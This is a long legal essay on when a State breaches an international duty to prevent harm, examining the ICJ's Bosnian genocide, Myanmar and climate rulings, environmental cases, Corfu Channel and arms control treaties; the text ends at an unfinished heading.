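In paragraphs 459 to 463, the International Court of Justice returned to causation to decide what Serbia owed. A State that commits a wrongful act must undo its consequences as far as possible and pay for damage it cannot undo. Serbia's wrongful act was its failure to try to prevent the genocide, so the Court had to decide which of Bosnia's losses that failure caused.

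To award compensation, the Court required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between Serbia's breach and the injury. This meant establishing, with a sufficient degree of certainty, that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had done its duty. The Court could not conclude this because, although Serbia had significant means of influence, nobody had shown that they would have been enough to stop Mladić in those few days. The Court therefore ordered no compensation, by thirteen votes to two. Bosnia received a formal declaration that Serbia had breached its duty, a remedy that international lawyers call satisfaction.

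The distinction is defensible, because a State can fail to do what it promised without that failure causing harm. If pressure from Belgrade would have had only a small chance of success, it would be harsh to make Serbia pay compensation for every death at Srebrenica.

But the Court placed the burden of uncertainty differently at each stage. In deciding whether there was a breach, it counted against Serbia its failure to show that it had taken any initiative. When it came to compensation, the Court counted against Bosnia the lack of proof that such an initiative would have worked, though it had said in paragraph 430 that proving what would have happened is generally difficult. A claimant will seldom be able to meet this standard when the killers belong to an independent army that might have ignored the state backing it.

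The Court could have looked for an option between full compensation and none. French courts, for instance, compensate for a lost chance, awarding part of the loss when proper care might have prevented it. The Court did not discuss that possibility in its judgment.

The Court relied on the Corfu Channel case of 1949 for its view that a declaration was enough, but that case is an awkward precedent. The declaration there was in Albania's favour, because the British navy had swept mines in Albanian waters without permission. Albania had to pay Britain about £844,000 for its own failure to warn of the mines. The effects of that failure were easier to trace than the effects of Serbia's. A warning would very probably have kept the British ships out of the minefield, while no one knows how Mladić would have responded to serious pressure from Belgrade.

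### Objections to the event requirement

Andrea Gattini and Marko Milanovic were among the judgment's early critics. Longobardo (2019), in *Is the Duty to Prevent Genocide an Obligation of Result*, later questioned the Court's view that the duty is an obligation of conduct that a court can assess only after a genocide has occurred.

Paragraphs 430 and 431 of the judgment are hard to reconcile. In paragraph 430, the Court said that the duty concerns a State's efforts, not their success. In paragraph 431, it said that however little effort a State makes, it does not breach the duty unless genocide occurs. Ago could defend this requirement because he classed prevention as a duty of result, but the International Law Commission had abandoned that classification by 1999. The Court treated prevention as a duty of conduct and kept the older rule that a breach occurs only when the event does, but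 gave no new reason for combining the two.

If the duty is to use all reasonable means to prevent genocide, as stated in paragraph 430, a State can fail to use them whether or not genocide occurs. One reply is that a State hasn't failed to "prevent" genocide if none occurs, just as nobody would say a sleeping lifeguard had failed to prevent a drowning on a day when no one got into trouble. That is a fair point about language, but it doesn't settle what a State has promised.

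A better defence is that the risk of genocide is hard to prove when none has happened. Genocide differs from other mass killing in the intent behind it, so a court would have to decide whether there was a serious risk that certain people would act with an intent on which they never acted. An actual genocide makes that finding much more secure. But the Court still had to assess the risk to decide when Belgrade should have recognised the danger, and it did so from the sort of evidence that would have existed even if the killers had changed their minds, such as military plans, known hatreds and diplomatic warnings.

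Defenders of the rule can also argue that if inaction in the face of a risk were already a breach, any other party to the Convention could accuse a government of failing to prevent a genocide that never took place. States owe the duty to all the other parties, and a party may bring a case without having been injured itself, as The Gambia did against Myanmar. Some caution is reasonable for so grave a charge. But this is an argument about what the rule ought to be. The Court didn't make it, and it would have less force for less inflammatory accusations.

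The rule also has a serious drawback, which the Bosnian case illustrates. Since the Court had found genocide only at Srebrenica, it did not ask what Belgrade had done about the massacres elsewhere. There may well have been a serious risk of genocide in other parts of Bosnia in 1992, even though the killings there were, on the evidence, not genocide. A government cannot know in advance whether a court will find that killings were genocide. Under the Court's rule, whether its inaction is a breach can therefore depend on what judges later decide about the perpetrators' intent.

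The same problem affects whole cases. In 2015, the Court ruled on Croatia and Serbia's claims against each other and found no genocide on either side. Under its 2007 rule, neither state could therefore be responsible for failing to prevent genocide.

### Orders to prevent genocide before any finding

A State that fears a genocide can go to court before any breach occurs. Once a case has begun, the Court can issue provisional measures, which are orders that protect the parties' rights until the final judgment. To obtain them, the applicant must show, broadly, that the rights it relies on are plausible and that they face an urgent risk of irreparable harm, but it need not yet prove its case.

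Bosnia obtained two such orders in 1993, the first of them more than two years before Srebrenica. They required the government in Belgrade to "take all measures within its power" to prevent genocide. In 2007 the International Court of Justice confirmed that the orders were binding and found, by thirteen votes to two, that Serbia had not complied with them.

Even there, the Court tied the failure to the event, finding non-compliance "in respect of the massacres at Srebrenica" and referring back to its reasoning on the Convention. It did not consider whether Belgrade had already disobeyed in 1993 or 1994 by doing too little. The only further remedy Bosnia received for this separate breach was another declaration. Bosnia had asked for symbolic compensation, but the Court refused because, for the purposes of reparation, this breach merged with the breach of the Convention.

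The Gambia sued Myanmar in November 2019 over the persecution of the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority in the country's west. In January 2020 all seventeen judges ordered protective measures. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide* reported that the Court said the Rohingya faced a continuing threat and Myanmar had to take all measures within its power to prevent the acts that the Convention prohibits. Myanmar also had to report on its compliance within four months. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the judges did not begin deliberating on whether genocide had occurred until early 2026, six years after the order.

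South Africa brought a similar case against Israel over the war in Gaza, and the Court ordered measures on 26 January and 28 March 2024. The first order required Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts against Palestinians in Gaza. Lawyers disagree about how much such orders imply. Wilde (2024), in a legal opinion on the duties of other States, treats the two orders as determinations at the level of plausibility. *Genocide Without Intent?* (2026), a law review article, is more sceptical. It says that the Court seemed to suggest the genocide claims against Myanmar and Israel were plausible, but that what this test requires remains unclear.

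These orders are compatible with the event requirement, because a court can order a State to prevent genocide without finding that any State has failed to prevent it. They also reduce the harm the requirement does in practice. A State that ignores a growing danger may not yet be in breach, but a court can still order it to act, which is most of what other States would want from a finding of breach at that stage.

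The remedy is limited, though. The Court can act only if a State is willing to sue and the Court has jurisdiction, which the Genocide Convention provides for disputes between its parties but many other treaties do not. Even then, an order may not prevent the harm, as the Srebrenica massacre took place while two of the Court's orders were in force.

An order can also contain duties that are easier to enforce than a general instruction to prevent genocide. If Myanmar had sent no report within four months, the date of its breach would have been clear, whatever had happened to the Rohingya by then.

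### The Myanmar judgment of 2026

On 19 November 2026, the Court found by nine votes to six in the Myanmar case that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, its first such finding against any State. According to Marko Milanovic's *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the judges disagreed mainly about the evidence. The majority kept the strict test for genocidal intent from the Bosnian case, under which genocide must be the only reasonable inference, but six dissenters accused it of applying the test more flexibly. If they are right, it will also be easier in future to prove the genocide that triggers a breach of the duty to prevent.

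Myanmar was also responsible for failing to prevent and punish genocide by individuals who acted alongside its security forces, according to *ICJ*, a page by the United Nations body that investigates crimes in Myanmar (IIMM). Myanmar failed to preserve evidence as the 2020 order required. Amos (2026), in *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD*, adds that Myanmar did nothing to prevent the crime when it knew, or should have known, of a serious risk, which is the standard of knowledge set in 2007.

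The International Court of Justice (2026), in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, may have departed from its 2007 judgment on when a State breaches the duty to prevent genocide (paragraphs 471 to 488). Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads the Court as recognising that a State may breach this duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. In 2007, the Court treated a serious risk only as the point at which the duty began to apply.

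The effect of such a change depends on how far it goes. In its narrower form, the breach would begin when the State ignored the risk, but only if genocide followed. Only the date of the breach would change, so Belgrade's would have started a few days before the killings at Srebrenica. In its broader form, the State would be in breach even if genocide never followed. The government that did nothing about its militia commander would then be responsible despite the car crash, and the event requirement would no longer hold even for genocide, the crime to which the Court had applied it.

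The ruling against Serbia did not depend on the broader form of the rule, because the Court had found that genocide took place. A State accused of ignoring a risk that never materialised could therefore argue that the Court has yet to hold any State responsible for doing so, but it would have a harder time relying on paragraph 431 as settled law.

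## The view that a failure of care is already the breach

Many international lawyers think that a State breaches a duty to prevent harm as soon as it fails to take the care the duty requires, whether or not any harm follows. They have developed this view mainly for environmental damage, the field in which Paul Reuter argued for it against Ago in 1978. The International Court of Justice seemed to reject the view in judgments of 2010 and 2015, but seemed to accept it in its 2025 opinion on climate change.

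### Why carelessness might be enough

Suppose a company stores toxic chemicals in a tank beside a river that flows into a neighbouring country. State inspectors check the tank every month. In January the government dismisses the inspectors to save money, although its engineers have warned that the tank is corroding. In June the tank is still intact.

If the State promised to use its best efforts to protect the river, it stopped keeping that promise in January. If the tank bursts in July, the neighbour will have losses to claim for, but the burst will not make the government's conduct in January any worse.

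The event requirement also makes a breach depend on luck. If another State had an identical tank and had also dismissed its inspectors, an earth tremor might split one tank and leave the other intact. Only the State with the split tank would have committed a wrongful act, though both governments behaved the same way and neither could control the tremor.

A government has to decide how much care to take before it knows whether anything will go wrong. In *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, a report for the Institut de Droit International, Brunnée and Schrijver (2023) wrote that a risk of significant harm triggers duties to prevent environmental harm, even if no harm has occurred. If a lawyer can tell the government what diligence requires at a given time, a court can later find that the government fell short at that time, even if no harm followed.

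The duty to end a continuing breach is also most useful to the neighbour while the tank is intact, because the State would then have to send the inspectors back.

This argument alone doesn't settle the question, because a legal system can treat the same carelessness in different ways. In England, a driver who takes a bend too fast and hits nobody may be guilty of careless driving, but no one can sue him for negligence, since that civil wrong requires damage. States could have agreed to take care, or only to answer for harm that their carelessness allowed. The view that they agreed to take care therefore needs support from treaties, State practice or judgments.

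### The pulp mill on the River Uruguay

Argentina and Uruguay share the River Uruguay, and a 1975 treaty governs how they use it. Each must protect the river from pollution. Each must also inform a joint commission of works that may affect the river, notify the other State and negotiate if it objects. Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on its bank without properly following these steps. Only one went ahead there, a mill near Fray Bentos built by the Finnish company Botnia. It started production in November 2007.

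In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the Court held by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties. Uruguay had not informed the commission before issuing its first environmental permits, and it had allowed construction before the negotiation period ended. But the Court found by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not breached its substantive duties, including the duty to prevent pollution.

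The distinction affected the remedy. Argentina wanted Uruguay to dismantle the mill, but it received only a declaration that Uruguay had broken the procedural rules. A breach of the duty to prevent pollution would have given Argentina a much better case for changing or closing the mill.

Lawyers often cite the judgment for the idea that a State cannot breach a substantive duty of prevention unless it causes harm, but the Court's reasoning gives that idea less support than the outcome suggests. The judges found no conclusive evidence that the mill had harmed the river or that Uruguay had failed to exercise due diligence, so they did not have to decide whether carelessness without harm would have breached the duty.

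The Court also wrote that a State does not exercise due diligence if it plans works liable to affect the river without assessing their potential effects on the environment. Uruguay had carried out such an assessment, but five years later the Court dealt with a State that had not.

### The road beside the San Juan

In December 2015 the Court decided two cases that Costa Rica and Nicaragua had brought against each other. One of Costa Rica's complaints was that Nicaragua had dredged the San Juan River without assessing the effects on its neighbour. The Court rejected this complaint because the dredging posed no risk of significant harm across the border, so the duty to assess did not arise.

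Nicaragua complained about a road that Costa Rica had begun building in late 2010, which runs beside the San Juan River for about 108 kilometres. The river belongs to Nicaragua, which feared that soil would wash into it. Costa Rica said that an emergency excused it from assessing the environmental effects in advance, and it produced studies only after the work had begun.

The Court found that the road carried a risk of significant harm and that no emergency justified skipping the assessment. The later studies did not make up for the missing assessment, because a State must evaluate the risk before it starts work. Costa Rica therefore breached this duty as soon as it began building, whatever happened to the river afterwards.

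The Court dismissed Nicaragua's claim under the duty to prevent harm itself because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. It calculated that the road added at most two per cent to the river's sediment.

This is difficult to reconcile with the 2010 judgment. If a State that carries out no assessment has not exercised due diligence, Costa Rica had not exercised it. Yet the Court found no breach of the duty whose standard is due diligence. This finding supports the event requirement better than anything else in environmental law, including *Pulp Mills*.

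The judgment is still not conclusive on whether a breach requires harm. Nicaragua had alleged that the road had already damaged the river, and the judges tested that allegation. They did not cite Article 14(3) or explain why a breach should require harm, but many readers concluded that it does. Brunnée and Schrijver observed in 2023 that the Court did not appear to regard a procedural failure as a violation of the harm prevention rule unless environmental harm resulted.

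### Objections from the bench

Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma dissented in *Pulp Mills*. Simma had sat on the International Law Commission when it dropped Ago's draft Article 23. The two judges mainly objected to how the Court had handled the scientific evidence, and thought it should have appointed its own experts. They also criticised the Court's distinction between procedure and substance. They argued that the substantive duties in environmental law are very elastic, so whether a State has followed the required procedure is an essential sign of whether it has met them. They found it hard to accept that Uruguay's procedural failures had no effect on the rest of the case.

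Al-Khasawneh and Simma treated the missing steps as evidence of a breach that other evidence could outweigh. A State might, for example, skip a notification and still supervise a factory well. They therefore did not say that carelessness alone is a breach.

Judge Joan Donoghue went further in a separate opinion in the 2015 cases. She regarded due diligence as the State's primary duty from the planning of a project until its end. She reasoned that a State that fails to take proper care at the planning stage can already be in breach, even if its neighbour has suffered no material damage. Damage matters later, when a court decides what reparation the State owes. On her account, the government that dismissed its inspectors would be in breach in January.

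Donoghue's separate opinion is not binding, and the majority did not adopt its reasoning. She later became the Court's president but left in early 2024, more than a year before the climate opinion.

### The climate opinion of 2025

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what States must do to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, and what legal consequences follow for States that have caused it significant harm. The Court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025, and the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) contains the full text.

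Paragraph 409 deals with the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, which binds every State, whatever climate treaties it has joined. The Court explained that a State is responsible if it does not take "all measures which were within its power" to prevent the harm, but not merely because it fails to achieve the desired result. It concluded that a State that does not exercise due diligence in performing this duty "commits an internationally wrongful act entailing its responsibility".

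The Court's 2025 wording closely follows paragraph 430 of its 2007 Bosnian judgment, but leaves out the word "manifestly", which had given governments some leeway. In the next paragraph of the 2007 judgment, the Court said that a state breaches the duty only if genocide occurs. It added no such condition in 2025. The Court's silence is weak evidence, but this was the natural place to state a similar condition if the judges thought one applied to the environmental duty.

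The Court's grammar gives some support to the event requirement. The Court wrote of measures that "were" within the State's power to prevent "the" significant harm, as though the harm had already occurred. But its concluding sentence is in the present tense and mentions only the lack of diligence.

In paragraph 427 the Court gave examples of conduct through which a State may fail to protect the climate, including subsidies for fossil fuels and licences to explore for them. Granting an exploration licence causes no emissions, and the company may take years to produce oil or never find any. If granting the licence can itself be wrongful, the breach may come long before the emissions. But the Court wrote only that such a failure "may constitute" a wrongful act, and it did not say when.

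In paragraph 444, the Court gave more examples, including a State's failure to prepare the national climate plan that the Paris Agreement requires, to assess environmental effects, or to regulate emissions with due diligence. The failure to regulate is substantive, and the Court listed it with the procedural failures without saying that it must cause harm.

In paragraph 445 the Court wrote that the duties to stop a wrongful act and not to repeat it apply "irrespective of the existence of harm". This implies that some wrongful acts cause no harm, but Costa Rica's failure to carry out an assessment was already an example of that. The passage therefore doesn't support the view that carelessness alone is a breach unless the Court also had failures to regulate in mind. The Court's list in paragraph 444 suggests that it did.

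### Brunnée's reading

Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, considers the Court's position as explicit as it could be. She argues that harm is not an element of the rule, because the rule is about preventing harm. A claimant seeking compensation must prove that the State caused harm. For any other remedy, the claimant need only show that the State's measures are not commensurate with the risk.

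She also thinks the Court has abandoned the sharp distinction it drew in 2010 and 2015 between substantive and procedural duties. In the climate opinion, it described the duty to prevent harm as having both substantive and procedural elements, and said that States exercise due diligence through both. A State that never assesses a serious risk could then violate the duty to prevent harm itself. On this reading, Nicaragua should also have won its other claim about the road.

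Her main quotation is weaker support than it looks because it joins two passages of the opinion on different questions. The statement that failing to protect the climate may be a wrongful act comes from paragraph 427, where the Court was discussing whose conduct counts as the State's. The words "whether the act causes harm or not" come from paragraph 433, which is about the causation of damage. Her conclusion may well be right, but paragraph 409 is better authority for it. She also does not mention Article 14(3), the rule that an opponent would cite first.

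A month after the opinion, the Institut de Droit International adopted its resolution on the environment beyond national borders. Under the resolution, States owe due diligence for activities that "may entail a risk of harm", including a low probability of disaster. When there are plausible indications of danger, a State must ensure that someone assesses the risk before the State permits the activity. The resolution also allows any State to invoke a breach.

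All of this fits Brunnée's view, but the resolution doesn't specify when a breach occurs. The resolution also isn't independent support, since she and Schrijver prepared it as rapporteurs.

### How much the Court left open

The Court came closest to Article 14 in paragraph 423. To work out when breaches of climate duties began, some States had relied on that article's rules about continuing acts and on Article 15, which covers a series of acts that together amount to a breach. The Court replied that timing depends on the facts about each State and was outside the scope of its opinion. David Scott, in Jahn, Vinken and El Mahmoud's collection *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026), writes that the Court appears at first "to dodge the question of temporality entirely".

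But most of the argument about timing concerned how far back responsibility goes. As Scott explains, large emitters such as the United States, Britain and France wanted the legal history to start in 1992, with the UN climate convention, while several more vulnerable States traced the problem back to colonial rule. A court can leave that question open and still consider carelessness a breach. Paragraph 423 shows that the Court did not interpret Article 14(3), but it is not evidence that the Court accepted an event requirement.

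In paragraph 429 the Court described the wrongful act as "actions or omissions causing significant harm to the climate system" that violate a State's obligations. Taken literally, these words make harm part of the wrong. But the Court was explaining that emissions are not wrongful in themselves, and it had made the same point in paragraph 427 without mentioning conduct that causes harm. It also had reason to use the phrase because the General Assembly had asked specifically about States that had caused harm. Lovleen Bhullar, also writing in Jahn and colleagues' collection, notes that the Court reframed the question to cover States that "may have" caused harm.

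Katalin Sulyok, writing in the same collection, distinguishes harmful emissions from wrongful ones. Every tonne of greenhouse gas warms the planet, but only some emissions result from a breach of law. Harm is therefore not enough to make an act wrongful, but this distinction leaves open whether harm is necessary.

In paragraph 433, the Court wrote that a state's responsibility does not depend on whether it caused damage. Ago would have agreed, because his rule required an event, not damage. A defender of that rule can therefore say that the Court was only repeating a familiar point.

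The reply is that the event and the damage are hard to separate here, though they are easy to tell apart when a mob attacks an embassy. The environmental duty is to prevent significant harm to the environment, so that harm is itself the event. If responsibility arises whether or not an act causes harm, it seems to arise whether or not the event occurs. One could still distinguish harm to the climate system, as the event, from a particular country's losses, as the damage. The Court did not word its opinion that carefully, and in paragraph 433 it was stating a general principle of responsibility, so a particular duty can still make harm a condition of breach.

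The facts of climate change are a bigger reason for caution than any of these phrases. The Court found that greenhouse gases have already caused significant harm to the climate system, so the event has happened and is continuing. Nobody asked the Court about a State that neglects a danger which never materialises, such as a corroding tank that an engineer repairs just in time. A later court could accept the whole opinion and still distinguish such a case.

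The opinion also has no binding force, but Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, expects it to become an authoritative point of reference and notes that such opinions often clarify law that does bind States. The Bosnian judgment, which expressly applied Article 14(3), bound only Bosnia and Serbia, so neither text formally outranks the other for other States.

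Even with these reservations, the natural meaning of paragraph 409 is that a lack of due diligence is wrongful in itself. It concerns the duty in question, whereas paragraphs 427 and 433 concern attribution and causation, and no judge voted against the opinion's conclusions. But the paragraph includes no explanation of how it fits with Article 14(3) or with the Court's own judgment about the road.

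### How a court could recognise too little care

Ago valued the event partly because a court can easily date it. Anyone who does not rely on the event needs another way to identify the breach.

Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, suggests that a court could judge a State's diligence from a set of indications, and he finds the beginnings of this approach in the climate opinion. A careful State would be likely to have a long-term climate strategy, medium-term targets, policies that match them, and assessments of major projects. If a State repeatedly failed to do such things, the court would presume that it was not exercising due diligence, and the State could try to rebut the presumption.

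The European Court of Human Rights did something similar in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), a case brought by an association of older Swiss women over the dangers of heatwaves. Mayer explains that the judges relied on several "critical lacunae" (gaps) in Switzerland's conduct to conclude that its conduct as a whole did not meet its obligation to protect private and family life.

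The advantage of this method is that a court does not have to set climate policy itself. Judge Georg Nolte, in a declaration attached to the climate opinion, denied that anyone could derive fixed limits on emissions from the general customary duty alone. A court can avoid deriving such limits by comparing a State's conduct with that State's own targets and with accepted procedures.

But the method is better at showing that a State is in breach than at showing when the breach began. If a government neglects its targets a little more each year, it is hard to say on which day the breach began. This may hardly matter to a claimant who wants the State to start taking care now, because the breach need only exist when the court gives judgment. The date matters more to a State that wants to justify countermeasures it took some months earlier. A specific duty, like the duty to assess a road before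 building it, gives a much clearer date.

### The law of the sea

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has come to similar conclusions about due diligence. In 2011 its Seabed Disputes Chamber advised on the duties of States that sponsor companies to mine the deep ocean floor. Nauru, a small Pacific island State, was sponsoring such a company and worried that it could not afford to pay for an accident.

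The chamber said that a sponsoring State must do its best to make the company obey the rules, but does not guarantee that it will. It added that a State fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of a risk, even when the science is uncertain. The International Court of Justice adopted this statement in 2025. The chamber did not require the risk to materialise first.

The chamber also interpreted a provision of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea that makes a sponsoring State liable for damage caused by its failure to meet its obligations. It concluded that the provision imposes no liability without damage, but called this an exception to customary law, under which a State can be responsible for such a failure even if no material damage results. This supports the view that carelessness is enough for a breach, although the chamber was discussing damage and did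 not consider whether the event to be prevented must occur.

In May 2024 the full tribunal gave its own opinion on climate change, at the request of a group of small island States. It held that greenhouse gases can pollute the sea and that States must take all necessary measures against this, under a stringent standard of diligence. It said that a State that does not comply incurs international responsibility, and did not add that the failure must first have caused harm. But it dealt with responsibility only in passing, because the island States had asked what the obligations were, not what follows from breaking them. The harm was also already under way, as it was in the Court's opinion a year later.

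As of August 2026, a fourth request for a climate opinion was pending before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, according to IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026).

### Deaths that did not occur

Human rights courts have more experience with cases in which harm was narrowly avoided. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a State must take reasonable steps to protect people's lives when it knows, or should know, of a serious danger.

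In 2001 the operators of a reservoir near Vladivostok released a large volume of water after heavy rain. The water flooded homes downstream, partly because the authorities had let debris clog the river channel despite warnings. In *Kolyadenko v. Russia* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life of the residents who brought the case, even though they had all survived.

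Ago could have accepted this result, because the flood was the event and the residents' survival affected only the damage. The case shows that a State can breach a duty to protect life even if nobody dies, but not that it can do so when no event occurs.

*R.R. v. Hungary* (2012) is harder to explain that way. A prisoner had given evidence against drug traffickers, and the authorities put his partner and children into a witness protection programme. They removed the family after he broke its rules. No one attacked the family, but the judges found that Hungary had violated their right to life, because it had not shown that the danger was over and had left them exposed to possible revenge. The judges told Hungary to provide adequate protection until the threat had ended.

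Human rights law may have a special reason for this approach. The convention gives each person a right to protection, and a person the State leaves exposed to killers has already lost it. One State's duty to another may not work the same way. Still, the judges found a breach from evidence of the danger alone, although the feared attack had not happened. In 1978 Ago knew of no international tribunal that had done so.

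## The view that the answer depends on how each duty is written

Ago and his critics may each have been right about only some duties. On a third view, Article 14(3) applies only where a State has undertaken to stop a particular event. States accept many other duties in order to prevent something, but these duties require them to take or refrain from a certain step, and a State is in breach as soon as it does otherwise. The date of a breach then depends on what the primary rule requires.

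The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) come close to this position. In the commentary on Article 14, the Commission wrote that the question of when a breach occurs "can only be answered by reference to the particular primary rule". It took the same approach to legislation. A State may breach some duties just by passing a law that conflicts with them. But if its officials can still apply the law in a way that respects the duty, there may be no breach until they fail to do so.

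The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits the execution of minors. In 1978, Schwebel described to the International Law Commission a hypothetical federal State whose central government had joined the covenant but had no power to abolish the death penalty nationally. He was inclined to think that this government would not be in breach until someone executed a minor, unless it had specifically promised to enact a law against such executions. But he did not mention Article 2 of the covenant, in which States undertake to adopt the laws needed to give effect to its rights. Under that article, a federal State that does nothing may be in breach before any execution.

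### Ago's test

In his seventh report to the International Law Commission, Ago proposed using the "direct" object of each duty to tell whether it fell under his rule. If that object is to prevent an event, the State is not in breach before the event. If the object is for the State to take a specific action, the State is in breach when it fails to take it, even if the action's main benefit would have been to make some later event less likely.

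Ago illustrated this with a group that organises and trains in one country in order to overthrow the government next door. He thought the host State breaches its duty if it does not dissolve the group as soon as it knows of the group's existence and aims, even if the group has not yet attacked. In his view, the duty's direct object was that independent States, out of mutual respect, should not shelter people who plan to overthrow one another's governments by violence, and the prevention of attacks was an indirect effect.

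The UN General Assembly had described the duty in similar terms in 1970. Under its declaration on friendly relations, a State must not acquiesce in "organized activities within its territory" directed towards terrorist acts or civil strife in another State.

In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), however, the International Court of Justice rejected the part of Uganda's claim that accused Zaire, as the Congo was then called, of tolerating anti-Ugandan rebels in its eastern mountains. The central government had almost no presence in the area, and the Court could not equate its failure to act there with toleration. The breach therefore seems to begin when a State knows of the group, can act against it and lets it stay.

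### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 four British warships left the port of Corfu and sailed north through the strait between the Greek island and Albania, using a channel that minesweepers had cleared. Outside the Bay of Saranda the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine. Another destroyer, the *Volage*, took it in tow and also struck a mine, but still brought it back to Corfu. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the channel. In the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), Britain put its losses at 44 dead and 42 injured and claimed £875,000.

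The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, finding that it must have known of the mines. Albania should have notified shipping in general of the minefield and warned the approaching warships, but did neither. According to the extract in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), the Court based these duties on general principles, including "elementary considerations of humanity" and every State's duty not to knowingly allow others to use its territory against the rights of other States. It did not base them on the Hague Convention of 1907, which applies in wartime.

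The deadlines for the notice and the warning were different. The Court accepted that if someone had laid the mines during the previous night, Albania might not have had time to notify the world's shipping. But an Albanian lookout post had reported the British ships at about one o'clock, and the *Saumarez* struck the mine shortly before three, so Albania had almost two hours to warn the ships.

When Quentin-Baxter raised the case in 1978, Ago told the International Law Commission that everything depended on the subject-matter of the duty. If Albania had to warn other States of the danger, it breached the duty by giving no warning. If it had to prevent the accident, it was in breach only when the accident happened because it had failed to prevent it. On the facts, the date of breach differs by less than two hours between the two readings. But if the ships had by chance missed every mine, Albania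 would have committed a wrongful act only on the first reading.

The Court's reasoning favours the duty to warn. The International Law Commission also read the case this way in 2001, when it described Albania's failure to warn as the basis of its responsibility. But the judgment does not show that Albania would have been responsible without an explosion. The two governments had asked the Court whether Albania was responsible for the explosions and for the resulting damage and deaths, so the Court had no reason to consider what would have followed if the ships had passed safely.

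### Polluting practices and discharges

Ago's distinction between taking measures against pollution and preventing a discharge works in the same way. Suppose two neighbouring States agree to ban by law the cleaning of ships' oil tanks near the coast from 1 January, and one of them passes no law. It is in breach on that day, even if no captain cleans a tank all year. If the treaty had required each State to prevent discharges of oil, that State would be in breach only when a ship discharged some.

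Treaties on dumping at sea show how drafters can change the date of a breach. On Ago's reading, States could not breach their 1958 duty to prevent pollution from radioactive waste until that pollution occurred. But under the London Protocol of 1996, parties "shall prohibit the dumping of any wastes or other matter", apart from a short list of exceptions. A party that leaves such dumping legal is in breach even if nobody has dumped anything.

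### Treaties that forbid the early stages

States have banned even the development of some weapons. In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons. The ban also covers germs and toxins in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful justification. The parties wanted to prevent biological warfare, but a State breaches Article I as soon as it begins to develop a weapon. The Soviet Union, a party from 1975, ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years afterwards. It was in breach throughout, whether or not it used the weapons.

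It can still be hard to say when development begins. Article I does not mention research, and the same early experiment may lead to a vaccine or a weapon, so a court might have to look at what the State intended.

Article IV of the convention, which covers private laboratories among others, requires each party to take any necessary measures "to prohibit and prevent" the development of these weapons on its territory. If this is a duty to prevent a given event, the event is somebody's development of a weapon, which may come years before an attack. Even under Ago's rule, a negligent State would then be in breach before anyone was hurt.

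In Article II of the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, States without nuclear weapons undertake "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them and "not to seek or receive any assistance" in making them. The treaty does not define manufacture. William Foster, who headed the United States arms control agency, told senators in 1968 that building a prototype would count as manufacture, as would making components useful only in a nuclear explosive. He did not think enriching uranium for a peaceful programme under inspection would be a breach. A State could breach the ban on seeking assistance much earlier, by asking another government for a bomb design, even if that government refused.

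Article III of the same treaty requires these States to accept inspections "with a view to preventing diversion" of nuclear energy to weapons. The purpose is clearly preventive, but a State that shuts out the inspectors is in breach even if all its uranium stays in civilian reactors.

Article III of the Genocide Convention makes several acts punishable besides genocide, among them "conspiracy to commit genocide", "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" and "attempt to commit genocide". These are crimes of individuals, but the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that States must not commit them either. A conspiracy is complete when the conspirators agree on the crime. Incitement is complete when someone publicly calls for it, and the UN tribunal for Rwanda held in 1998 that this is punishable even if nobody responds. An attempt begins when someone starts to carry out the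 crime, whether or not they succeed. A government whose ministers agree to exterminate a minority is therefore in breach that day, whereas under the 2007 judgment a government that merely ignores a militia's plans is in breach only once genocide is committed.

The convention also contains an ordinary duty to legislate. In Article V, parties undertake to enact the laws needed to give the convention effect, including penalties for genocide. A State that never enacts them is in breach even if no genocide ever occurs.

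The International Law Commission cited Article III of the Genocide Convention as a particularly comprehensive example of a rule that prohibits the early stages of wrongful conduct. It also cited the United Nations Charter, which prohibits the "threat or use of force". If a rule forbids a threat, an attempt or incitement, that act is wrongful in itself. A State that threatens an unlawful invasion has broken the Charter even if it never invades.

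States could use the same method for AI by agreeing to ban the training of a certain kind of system instead of the harm it might cause.

On this view, the main kinds of duty and their moments of breach are as follows.

| What the State must do | Example | When it is in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain from an early step | Developing biological weapons; conspiring to commit genocide | When it takes the step |
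| Take a specified step | Warning ships of a minefield; banning a polluting practice | When the deadline passes, or when it has had a fair opportunity to act |
| Not tolerate a dangerous situation | A group training to overthrow a neighbouring government | When it knows of the situation, could end it and does not |
| Exercise due diligence | Regulating greenhouse gas emissions | When its care falls below the standard |
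| Prevent a given event | An attack on an embassy; genocide, under the 2007 judgment | When the event occurs, if its care was inadequate |

### Does the classification assume its answer?

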